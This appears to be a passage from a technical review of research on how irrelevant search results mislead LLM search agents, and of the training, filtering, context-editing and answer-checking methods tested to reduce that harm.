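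Liu and colleagues found that runs that ended in wrong answers were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as those that ended in right ones, and that most of the extra searching came after the agent had found its last new piece of evidence. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), a study of agents that search a collection of 800 PDF documents, also reports that agents persist in unproductive loops. An agent stuck on a wrong candidate would behave this way, but so would one facing a question that is too hard for it. Liu and colleagues did not test whether distractors had made the queries worse.

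The agents rarely repeated themselves word for word. Five of the six sent a nearly identical query in 1.5% of their moves or fewer, and 44% to 70% of moves went to what Liu and colleagues call a new angle, a query that shares less than a quarter of its words with the previous one. For example, "Whitcombe herbarium Portugal letters" counts as a new angle after "Clara Whitcombe Lisbon botanical garden" because the two queries share one of eight distinct words. The agent is still pursuing the same mistake, so a measure of shared words can miss that it is stuck in a loop.

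They also tested whether extra documents confuse a model that reads without searching. GPT-4o answered 87.4% of the questions when given only the gold documents and 87.5% when given all the relevant documents. But the extra documents also contained evidence for the question, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4o would ignore true distractors.

### Counting wrong turns by hand

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, looked more directly for the effect of irrelevant results. They ran GPT-4.1 on the GAIA tasks with smolagents, the library that Lee and colleagues used. A manager model split each task into sub-tasks, and a worker searched for what each one needed. The researchers reviewed the records by hand and found that in 24.0% of searches, the worker failed to recognise irrelevant results and followed a wrong path. In 13.5% of sub-tasks, this led directly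 to a wrong conclusion.

The 24.0% excludes searches in which the worker recognised and rejected irrelevant results, so the share of searches that returned such results was probably higher.

The gap between the two figures could mean that workers often recovered, or it could come from a few long failures. If every sub-task had taken exactly one search, 44% of the wrong paths would have ended without a wrong conclusion. But sub-tasks can take several searches, and a worker stuck in a loop adds many wrong paths and only one wrong conclusion.

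Of the evidence here, these figures come closest to measuring how often irrelevant results mislead agents. But they are judgements about cause, since nobody repeated the searches without the irrelevant results. They also come from one older model and one agent design.

A second test, called IBIS, isolates a single decision. Zhang and colleagues gathered 245 searches whose results were clearly irrelevant, so the right move was to search again. They showed each model the results both as the output of its own search and as outside information, although the queries had come from Qwen3-max.

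GPT-4.1 searched again in 59.2% of cases when the results came from outside, but in only 20.4% when they seemed to come from its own search. All six general-purpose models tested did worse with their "own" results, by 14 to 39 points. In 209 other cases, where the right move was to open a page, the same framing made the models slightly more accurate. The framing evidently made them more likely to open pages, whether or not the pages were relevant. This resembles how models relied on their own earlier output in the ledger and in conversations.

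### Giving an agent the wrong answer before it searches

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested how a suggested answer affects an agent's search. They ran two open models, Qwen3.5 (35 billion parameters) and Nemotron (30 billion), on 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus. They put a wrong answer into the conversation as a tentative guess, then let the agent search for up to 20 rounds. For most questions, the wrong answer was one the model itself had given without any documents. Other runs had no hint, or had the correct answer as a hint. All figures in the table are percentages.

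| Model | Hint | Correct answers | Answers naming the wrong candidate | Gold documents found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | None | 29 | 2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | Wrong | 26 | 10 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | Correct | 46 | 2 | 57.9 |
| Nemotron | None | 13 | 3 | 24.6 |
| Nemotron | Wrong | 19 | 21 | 31.4 |
| Nemotron | Correct | 34 | 1 | 35.2 |

The wrong hint made both agents more likely to give the wrong candidate, but it had no clear effect on accuracy. Qwen3.5's score fell by 3 points and Nemotron's rose by 6. When the researchers repeated Qwen3.5's run without a hint, it scored 25% rather than the original 29%, so differences of this size may be due to chance. On questions this hard, the hint seems mostly to have replaced one wrong answer with another.

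#### Did the wrong candidate change the search?

Qwen3.5's queries did mention the candidate more often after a wrong hint, by 9 percentage points. Nemotron's did so by only 2. To see whether the results changed as well, Pagadala and colleagues compared the first 50 pages from pairs of runs. Their measure was the Jaccard distance,

$$d(A, B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of pages. It is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. For Qwen3.5, the distance between a run with the wrong hint and a run without it was 63.9%. Between two runs without a hint it was 63.8%. Nemotron's results showed no clear change either. The candidate entered more of the queries, then, but there is no sign that it pulled the search off course.

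This counts against a strong query loop, though the test could have missed one. The distance measures how many pages differ but not what they are about, so the new pages could have favoured the wrong candidate. Because the candidate was usually the model's own guess, the agent may have searched for it even without the hint. The hint was also tentative and had no supporting text, whereas a page about the wrong Whitcombe looks like evidence.

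The results with the correct hint suggest that the loop can help an agent. When the right answer was in the conversation from the start, both agents found more gold documents, perhaps because a query that names the right answer tends to find pages about it. Even so, they ended up with that answer only 46% and 34% of the time. Agents evidently don't stick very firmly to a tentative candidate, whether it is right or wrong.

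Pagadala and colleagues also raised the number of results per search from five to 20 while keeping the wrong hint. In the earlier illustration, this would raise the chance that a search returns a hard distractor from 23% to 64%. The share of gold documents the agents found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy changed by only 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to 6.0. The extra distractors may have cancelled the benefit of the extra evidence, but a simpler explanation is that the agents opened gold pages no more often than before.

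#### Putting the right page in front of the agent

Smaller experiments on 25 or 26 questions per model tested whether agents would use good evidence once they had it. The researchers placed a gold page at the top of the first search results. Without a hint, Qwen3.5 opened a decisive source in 40% of runs and Nemotron in 38%. With the wrong hint, Qwen3.5 did so in 36% and Nemotron in 46%, so the hint made no consistent difference. Compared with ordinary search, placing the page raised Qwen3.5's accuracy by 22 points and Nemotron's by 10, though Nemotron's gain could be chance.

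Putting the decisive passage directly into the context worked better, raising accuracy over ordinary search by 57 points for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. But in 19 of 51 such runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached the 20-round limit and then gave no answer, although it had the passage from the start. It got only 21 of 52 runs right as a search agent, compared with 89% when it was given the same passages and no search tool.

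That is a large loss from letting a model search. It isn't evidence of distractor amplification, because the agent had no matching run with only clean search results. Also, most of the failures were missing answers rather than wrong ones. When Nemotron gave an answer the scoring program could read, it was right in 21 of 26 cases.

### What would show that a distractor was to blame

The crossword case is the clearest evidence in these studies that irrelevant text changed a later query, because the words "South Sudanese" had only one likely source. The GAIA count suggests that such wrong turns are common, although it depends on the researchers' judgement. IBIS shows that models often follow irrelevant results, but it varied who seemed to have made the search, and it stopped after one decision.

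The 16.7 further calls and Liu and colleagues' long unproductive searches are evidence only that agents struggle to recover from mistakes, whatever the cause. Agents can make such mistakes without a distractor. Liu and colleagues describe a question about a state bird, where the answer was Idaho's mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 began by misreading the question's clue about a neighbouring country. It then settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the clues that didn't fit, and answered with a Himalayan bird.

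BrowseComp-Plus would allow a direct test because its document collection is fixed. An experimenter could delete the irrelevant page where the agent found a name it used in a query, then restart the agent from just before the page appeared. Each case would need many restarts, with and without the page, because two runs of the same agent on the same question already differ in most of the pages they retrieve.

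## What reduces the harm?

Several measures raise a model's accuracy when its input contains distractors, but few experiments show that they make distractors less harmful to an agent. The best-controlled experiments test training, mostly in models that answer in one pass. Changes to the software around the model have helped agents solve more tasks, but some of the improvement comes from longer searches or better answer checking, which would help even without distractors.

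These measures act at different points. In the search for Clara Whitcombe, a filter could have kept the painter's page out of the context, and deleting old results could have removed it later. Neither would have corrected a note that already contained "Lisbon". Training could in principle help at every step, because it changes how the model treats whatever it reads.

### Training on distracting passages

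Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on example inputs and the outputs it should give. In 2024, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues used it to make RAG models more robust. According to Amiraz and colleagues, the training mixed relevant and irrelevant passages and added examples with deliberately irrelevant passages, sampled from the top search results.

Amiraz and colleagues built a harder training set from 800 Natural Questions queries, each with five passages in random order. In half the examples, one passage was relevant and the other four were the most distracting they had found or generated. In the other half, all five were distracting, but the target was still the correct answer. For comparison, they trained the same models on the top five results of an ordinary search, with and without a reranker.

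The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell gives the scores without fine-tuning, after training on reranked search results, and after training on hard distractors.

| Test questions | No passage has the answer | A passage has the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 12.8, 19.9, 32.0 | 56.7, 63.2, 59.8 |
| PopQA | 8.7, 18.0, 21.6 | 61.3, 75.1, 71.2 |
| TriviaQA | 39.8, 58.4, 68.9 | 86.4, 87.5, 87.0 |
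| WebQA | 19.0, 30.4, 36.8 | 53.8, 59.6, 59.7 |

Training on hard distractors helped most when none of the passages contained the answer. When one did, it was usually no better than training on ordinary search results, and on two of the four test sets it was 3 to 4 points worse. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B gained more evenly, and its overall accuracy on all four test sets was highest when it was trained on hard distractors.

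When no passage has the answer, the model can be right only by remembering it, so the training seems to have taught the models to fall back on memory when the passages look unhelpful. That is useful for well-known facts in a single pass, but it would not help with an obscure botanist the model never read about. An agent should usually search again then instead of answering. Amiraz and colleagues did not test the trained models as agents.

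### Rewarding the model for using the right source

Lee and colleagues tried fine-tuning too, but got their best results from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a problem and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Their Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE) gives credit for finding the useful part of the input as well as for the final answer. It works as follows:

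1. Each training item has a question and may also have a distractor, a hint or both. The hint is an encyclopedia-style text with useful background that doesn't state the answer.
2. The model reasons about the question and copies or paraphrases the useful information into a marked reference section.
3. A second model, acting as judge, compares that section with the correct reference and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
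4. The judge also rewards a correct final answer.
5. The training algorithm compares the attempts at the same question and adjusts the model accordingly.

The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In its standard form, it scores attempt $i$ by comparing its reward $r_i$ with those of the other attempts:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)},$$

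where $G$ is the number of attempts, three in this case. A positive $\hat{A}_i$ makes the attempt more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose all three attempts reach the right answer, but one cites the distractor and got there by luck or from memory. If only the answer is rewarded, all three get the same reward and the model learns nothing from comparing them. If citing the right reference earns another point, the rewards are 2, 2 and 1. Normalized within the group, these become about 0.7, 0.7 and −1.4, so training discourages the attempt that cited the distractor. Lee and colleagues report that the share of the model's reasoning that followed distractors fell steadily during training with RARE.

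#### How much it helped

Lee and colleagues compared RARE with prompting, fine-tuning on the same data, and rewarding only the answer. The table gives each method's average NoisyBench score with hard distractors.

| Model | Untrained | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Answer reward | Answer reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
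| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Fine-tuning made both Qwen models much worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages abilities a model already had. Amiraz and colleagues' fine-tuning did not have this effect, but they trained non-reasoning models to give short factual answers, whereas Lee and colleagues trained reasoning models and tested them on tasks ranging from mathematics to customer service.

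Most of the improvement for the two smaller models came from reinforcement learning with the ordinary answer reward. RARE added about 2 points to each model's average. These averages are harmonic means, which exaggerate changes in very low scores. The eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's harmonic mean rose by 306% from start to finish, but its arithmetic mean over the same eleven datasets rose only from about 27 to 42.

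RARE should matter most when a model has to choose between documents. On the three datasets that test this (SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue), it beat the answer reward alone by an average of about 2 points for each Qwen model but was about 3 points worse for the DeepSeek model. All the models trained with RARE still improved on their untrained scores on these datasets, by an average of 3 to 14 points. The hard distractors in these datasets came from the original benchmarks, so the training helped with more than the artificial distractors in the training set.

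One of the largest gains that Lee and colleagues report appears to be a mistake. They say RARE raised Qwen3-4B's average with random documents from 35.7 to 55.5, or by 55.4%. But the harmonic mean of the eleven scores in that row is 44.6, a gain of about 25%, and even the arithmetic mean is only 51.0. Much of RARE's advantage over the answer reward alone in this condition comes from one logic test, BBEH-Mini, where it scored 33.4 against 15.9. If RARE had also scored 15.9 on that test, its average would have been 39.4, close to the answer reward's 38.1.

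The starting scores are also uncertain. With hard distractors, the untrained four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averages 32.7 in the paper's main results but 24.6 in the training table. The difference is especially large on AIME25, the competition mathematics set, where the scores are 59.3 and 14.4. If 32.7 is the right starting point, RARE improved the average by less than a point. Judging by the table labels, Lee and colleagues may have used different versions of the model, although they write in their appendix that they trained the version from the main results.

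Lee and colleagues also found that RARE improved scores on clean input. This makes it more attractive in practice, but it also means a higher score with distractors doesn't show that a model resists them better. Showing that would require a smaller gap between clean and noisy scores.

#### Training for agents

Lee and colleagues tested RARE on TauBench's multi-turn customer-service tasks. With hard distractors, RARE raised Qwen3-4B's score on the retail tasks from 13.0 to 22.4, but the answer reward alone raised it to 23.1. On the airline tasks, RARE raised the score from 31.4 to 35.3, compared with 33.5 for the answer reward alone. Qwen3-30B's scores fell slightly on both sets of tasks.

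NoisyBench places its distractors before the task, whereas a search agent keeps finding new ones. Lee and colleagues report no results for RARE-trained models in the smolagents set-up, where agents without RARE training had lost more accuracy than single-pass models. The limited test of RARE in an agent therefore could not show whether it reduces amplification.

Zhang and colleagues, who built the IBIS test of how agents judge their own search results, trained a model on a decision that search agents face repeatedly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and then used reinforcement learning at the moment just after its first search, when it must open a page, search again or stop. The reward was

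$$R = 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.9\,R_{\text{action}},$$

so most of the credit went to choosing the right action and a little to using the right format. Rewarding this one decision avoids a difficulty with rewards for final answers, which credit or blame every step of a long search together.

When the results were irrelevant, the trained model searched again in 66.9% of cases if the search seemed to be its own and in 68.6% if the results came from outside. This gap of less than 2 points is much smaller than the general-purpose models' gaps of 14 to 39 points. However, the researchers used the same procedure to generate the training examples and the test, so the gap might be larger with other kinds of search results. The model also scored 63.6% on GAIA, slightly more than GPT-4o in the same agent, but the main results do not include an untrained Qwen3-8B for comparison, so they do not show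 how much the training contributed.

### Why prompts helped so little

Telling a model how to deal with distractors takes far fewer resources than training it to do so. Lee and colleagues tried Corpus-in-Context prompting, which is designed to help models find and use passages from a large collection inside the prompt. Across the two Qwen models and three kinds of distractor, the effect on the average score ranged from a 6.2% drop to a 2.0% gain.

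With hard distractors, the prompt raised the DeepSeek model's average from 6.3 to 14.4. Nearly all of that gain came from the retail score, which rose from 0.8 to 3.5. That increase alone would have lifted the average to 14.1. With random chat history, the same prompt lowered the model's average from 23.0 to 16.7.

They also tried three methods that use a language model to improve the instructions or notes that another model receives:

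- GEPA repeatedly rewrites the prompt after a model has reviewed earlier results.
- Dynamic Cheatsheet builds up a set of notes that the model can reuse on later problems.
- Agentic Context Engineering keeps a structured "playbook", which could grow to 80,000 tokens in this experiment, and uses separate roles to review results and update it.

None of the three methods brought a clear improvement. Lee and colleagues say that the methods removed only some of the noise and sometimes discarded information that the task needed. Distractors can also mislead the models doing the editing. But these methods mostly collect general lessons from past problems, and a lesson such as "check the person's profession" doesn't remove the painter's page from the next search. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about methods that filter or delete particular pieces of text.

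The order of the input also matters. Lee and colleagues found that models did worse when long distractors came after the question, apparently because the models lost track of the question. They recommend putting the question last. In an agent's context, the question usually comes first and the tool outputs follow it. Repeating the question after each tool output would be an easy change to test.

### Filtering search results away from the agent's history

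Filtering removes distractors before they enter the context, so it could prevent both wrong answers and bad queries. But a filter that misses some distractors may achieve little. Until almost no hard distractors remained in Gao and colleagues' experiment, removing them helped mostly by shortening the context.

An agent can also be bad at judging its own search results. In the IBIS test, models were much more likely to accept irrelevant results when the search appeared to be their own. Zhang and colleagues therefore built NIS-Agent, which moves this judgement to a separate context. Before the agent opens a page, a model receives only the task, the query, and the titles and summaries of the results, without the history that led to the query. It then selects the pages worth opening, or rewrites the query if none looks relevant.

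The table compares the models' decisions on IBIS with their own search in the context and in the isolated filter. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Rejected irrelevant results: own search | Rejected irrelevant results: isolated filter | Opened a useful page: own search | Opened a useful page: isolated filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.1 | 75.5 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.8 | 79.6 | 95.2 | 93.3 |
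| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4 | 46.1 | 98.1 | 98.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.4 | 86.9 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 71.8 | 100.0 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-max | 26.1 | 50.6 | 97.6 | 99.5 |

The filter helped every model reject irrelevant results, and most models missed few useful pages. Without the filter, GPT-4o opened pages almost regardless of their content. The filter made it far more selective, but it then missed 18 of 209 useful results. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini rejected even more irrelevant results when search results were simply presented as outside information, but they also opened fewer useful pages.

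In a full agent, GPT-4o averaged 9.8 searches per question with no filter, 8.9 with a filter that could see the agent's history and 7.6 with the isolated one. This comparison covered only 50 GAIA questions and doesn't show whether the isolated filter led to more correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues also read through NIS-Agent's remaining failures. When isolation caused the failure, the filter had usually rejected a useful page because its summary looked irrelevant. For example, the answer might be a figure deep inside a company's annual report, while the search result shows only the report's title and date. These cases were rare, and the agent could often recover by finding the same evidence on another page.

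### Checking the answer in a fresh context

The other part of NIS-Agent acts when the manager model, which directs the search, first proposes a final answer. It extracts the reasoning from the record as a list of steps, each linked to the observations or earlier steps that support it. A model then checks each link separately and sends any objections to the manager, which can accept or reject them.

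If the agent records its evidence as a list of steps, a checker can test a conclusion without reading everything else the agent found. In one GAIA question, for example, the agent has to name the fruits in a painting that were also on an ocean liner's breakfast menu, in clockwise order from the top of the painting. The list has separate steps for the fruits in the painting, the identity of the ship, its menu and the overlap, so the checker can test whether "pears, bananas" follows from the recorded fruits and menu. This could catch a conclusion that no observation supports, but it may not catch a page about the wrong person if the agent recorded that page as evidence about the right one.

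On GAIA, the complete system answered 61.8% of the questions correctly with GPT-4o, compared with 54.9% for the smolagents research agent it started from. Removing only the filter lowered the score to 59.4%, and removing only the answer check lowered it to 57.0%. With only the first stage of the check, the score was 58.8%. This version of GAIA has 165 questions, so the filter accounts for about four correct answers and the full check for about eight, differences small enough that they could be due to chance.

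The combined improvement is more convincing because it appeared with two models and on two sets of questions. With GPT-4.1, accuracy on GAIA rose from 59.4% to 67.9%. On WebWalkerQA, a test of browsing websites, NIS-Agent beat the original agent by 11 points with GPT-4o and 6 points with GPT-4.1. NIS-Agent also used a third fewer tokens on GAIA, mainly because the model read less.

However, some of the gain is probably unrelated to distractors. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems with no added distractors, GPT-4.1 scored 68.7% with the same answer check, up from 35.3% with an ordinary check of its reasoning. The GAIA experiment also lacks a version with clean search results, so we can't tell how much of the harm from distractors the system removed.

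#### Splitting the work between agents

A manager–worker system already keeps most irrelevant text from the manager, because the worker reads the pages in its own context and sends the manager a report. If the report contains a misleading conclusion, that conclusion still reaches the manager.

*Decoupling Reasoning from Action* (Sompalle, 2026) compared a single GPT-4o agent with two designs that divided planning, execution and memory. One kept a shared memory, and the other separated all three roles. Each design attempted 15 tasks at every level from 6 to 25 distractors. All three completed every task, so the experiment couldn't show whether separation prevents failures.

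With few distractors, the single agent scored higher than the fully separated one on all five measures of quality, which included planning and choice of tools. Sompalle suggests that the single agent benefits from seeing the full record of what it has done. Its running time more than tripled as distractors were added, from 71 to 231 seconds, while the separated design's rose from 189 to 260. The separated design was still slower with 25 distractors.

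### Deleting old tool outputs

Deleting old tool outputs stops the agent from rereading a distractor at every later turn. Anthropic reports that context editing, which includes clearing old tool results, improved performance by 29% over a baseline on an internal test of search agents. Adding a memory tool, which lets the agent store important findings outside the context, raised the improvement to 39%. Anthropic does not give the underlying scores.

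These gains may come mostly from having more room in the context. In another test, context editing let agents complete 100-turn searches that would otherwise have failed because the context was full. Deleting anything large would help with that, whether it was a distractor or a page the agent had finished with. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar explanation for its results on BrowseComp. It compares summarising old tool results, discarding old context and combining the two, and credits the large improvements to the extra computation available to the model.

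An experimenter could isolate the effect on distraction by using tasks short enough to fit in the context and allowing every agent the same number of searches. The experiment would delete irrelevant tool outputs for some agents, replace them with neutral text of the same length for others, and keep them for the rest. If the agents with neutral text did as well as those with deletions, and both did better than the agents that kept the distractors, the benefit would come from removing misleading content.

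Deletion can come too late to prevent harm. The clearing in He's guide starts by default only at 100,000 tokens, but in the case of the supposed South Sudanese economist, the misleading preview appeared in the agent's next query. By the time a program clears such a page, the agent may have searched for its contents several times and written a conclusion in its notes.

Clearing the agent's reasoning as well would remove some of those conclusions, but it would also remove good ones. It would also cost money, because it loses some of the savings from prompt caching, in which a service reuses its processing of the unchanged beginning of a context. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Context editing*, clearing the reasoning invalidates the cache from the point of the deletion onwards.

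Deletion can also remove evidence whose value becomes clear only later, such as the list of ferns that showed Clara Whitcombe was a botanist.

#### Choosing what to keep

The simplest rule is to keep only the most recent outputs. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) compares this rule with keeping the full history and with keeping recent outputs plus a summary of the older ones, on tasks such as entering expenses in business software. The comparison separates the effect of deleting old text from the effect of summarising it.

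The paper also suggests that it might be better to keep the outputs the agent referred to most recently instead of the newest ones. This would keep an old page that the agent still needs, but it would also keep a distractor that the agent believes, because an agent that keeps mentioning Lisbon would keep referring to the painter's page.

### Summarising and learning what to keep

A summary can preserve useful findings after the original pages are gone. But if the model writing it has already been misled, the summary will probably preserve the mistake and may leave out the details that would expose it, as the note about Lisbon did.

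A better-organised summary could help. *ACM* (2026) describes an earlier method, AgentFold, in which the agent replaces a series of turns with a record of what it explored, what it concluded and what remains open. If "Lisbon" were listed as an open question, the agent might check it in a later turn, but listing it as a conclusion would make the mistake seem more reliable. Such mistakes would be easier to find if the record also listed the source of each conclusion and who that source is about.

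Some newer systems learn what to keep, but it is hard to decide which edits deserve credit during training. Suppose an agent deletes both a distractor and the gold passage, then finds the answer elsewhere. Rewarding the whole run encourages both deletions. *ContextPilot* (2026) looks for edits that change the context or the model's uncertainty in important ways, runs several continuations from those points and compares how they end. It credits each edit based on the outcomes of all the runs that include it. The system also gives the agent tools for planning, long-term memory and moving text out of the context.

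Another approach leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate model to prepare its context, as *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) does with AdaCoM. *CarryOn* (2026) similarly adapts the context to what the agent needs at each decision. Because the separate model didn't write the queries, it may judge their results more objectively, as the isolated filter did in Zhang and colleagues' test. But it still has to read the distractors, and if it deletes useful evidence, the agent may have no sign that it existed.

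The benefit may also depend on the agent's ability. *ACM* concludes from a case study with a small Qwen3 model that context management has a measurable effect only when the underlying model can sustain long searches on hard tasks. A test on a weak agent could therefore show no benefit even if the method would help a stronger one. Serval's reminders and Sinha and colleagues' shorter windows worked on simple running tasks, where it was obvious what the model needed to carry forward, whereas in an open-ended search the model must also decide what matters.

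### Making the agent take another step

Sometimes an agent needs to keep working rather than read less. *Are Tools All We Need?* introduces G-STEP, a small classifier that runs when an agent is about to answer without making another tool call. It uses 120 features of the agent's state, such as signs of uncertainty and the contents of the last tool output. If it estimates a 5% or greater chance that the agent should continue, the program requests at least one more tool call.

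The researchers trained the classifier on questions the agent had already attempted. It learned to accept correct answers and to continue mainly where the agent was wrong but the same model was right without tools. On new arithmetic questions, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.64% to 69.12%. A version that also made the model reason in words before its next call reached 74.88%, still below the 82.64% the model scored without tools. Qwen3-32B gained only about 4 points on arithmetic. On HotpotQA, G-STEP added 1.8 points for Qwen3-4B and slightly lowered the scores of the other two models.

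G-STEP mostly fixes a tendency to stop before finishing the calculation. Qwen3-4B already had that problem on clean input, and adding distractors barely changed its accuracy as an agent, so the improvement is not evidence of resistance to distractors. G-STEP also uses a low threshold, letting an agent stop only when the classifier estimates a less than 5% chance that continuing will help. Comparing G-STEP with a rule that always requires one more call would show how much the classifier contributes.

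In a search, an extra turn might give the agent time to notice that the Whitcombe who died in Lisbon was a painter, or it might lead to another query about Lisbon. HotpotQA, where the agents did search, is the closer test, and there the forced extra step made little difference.
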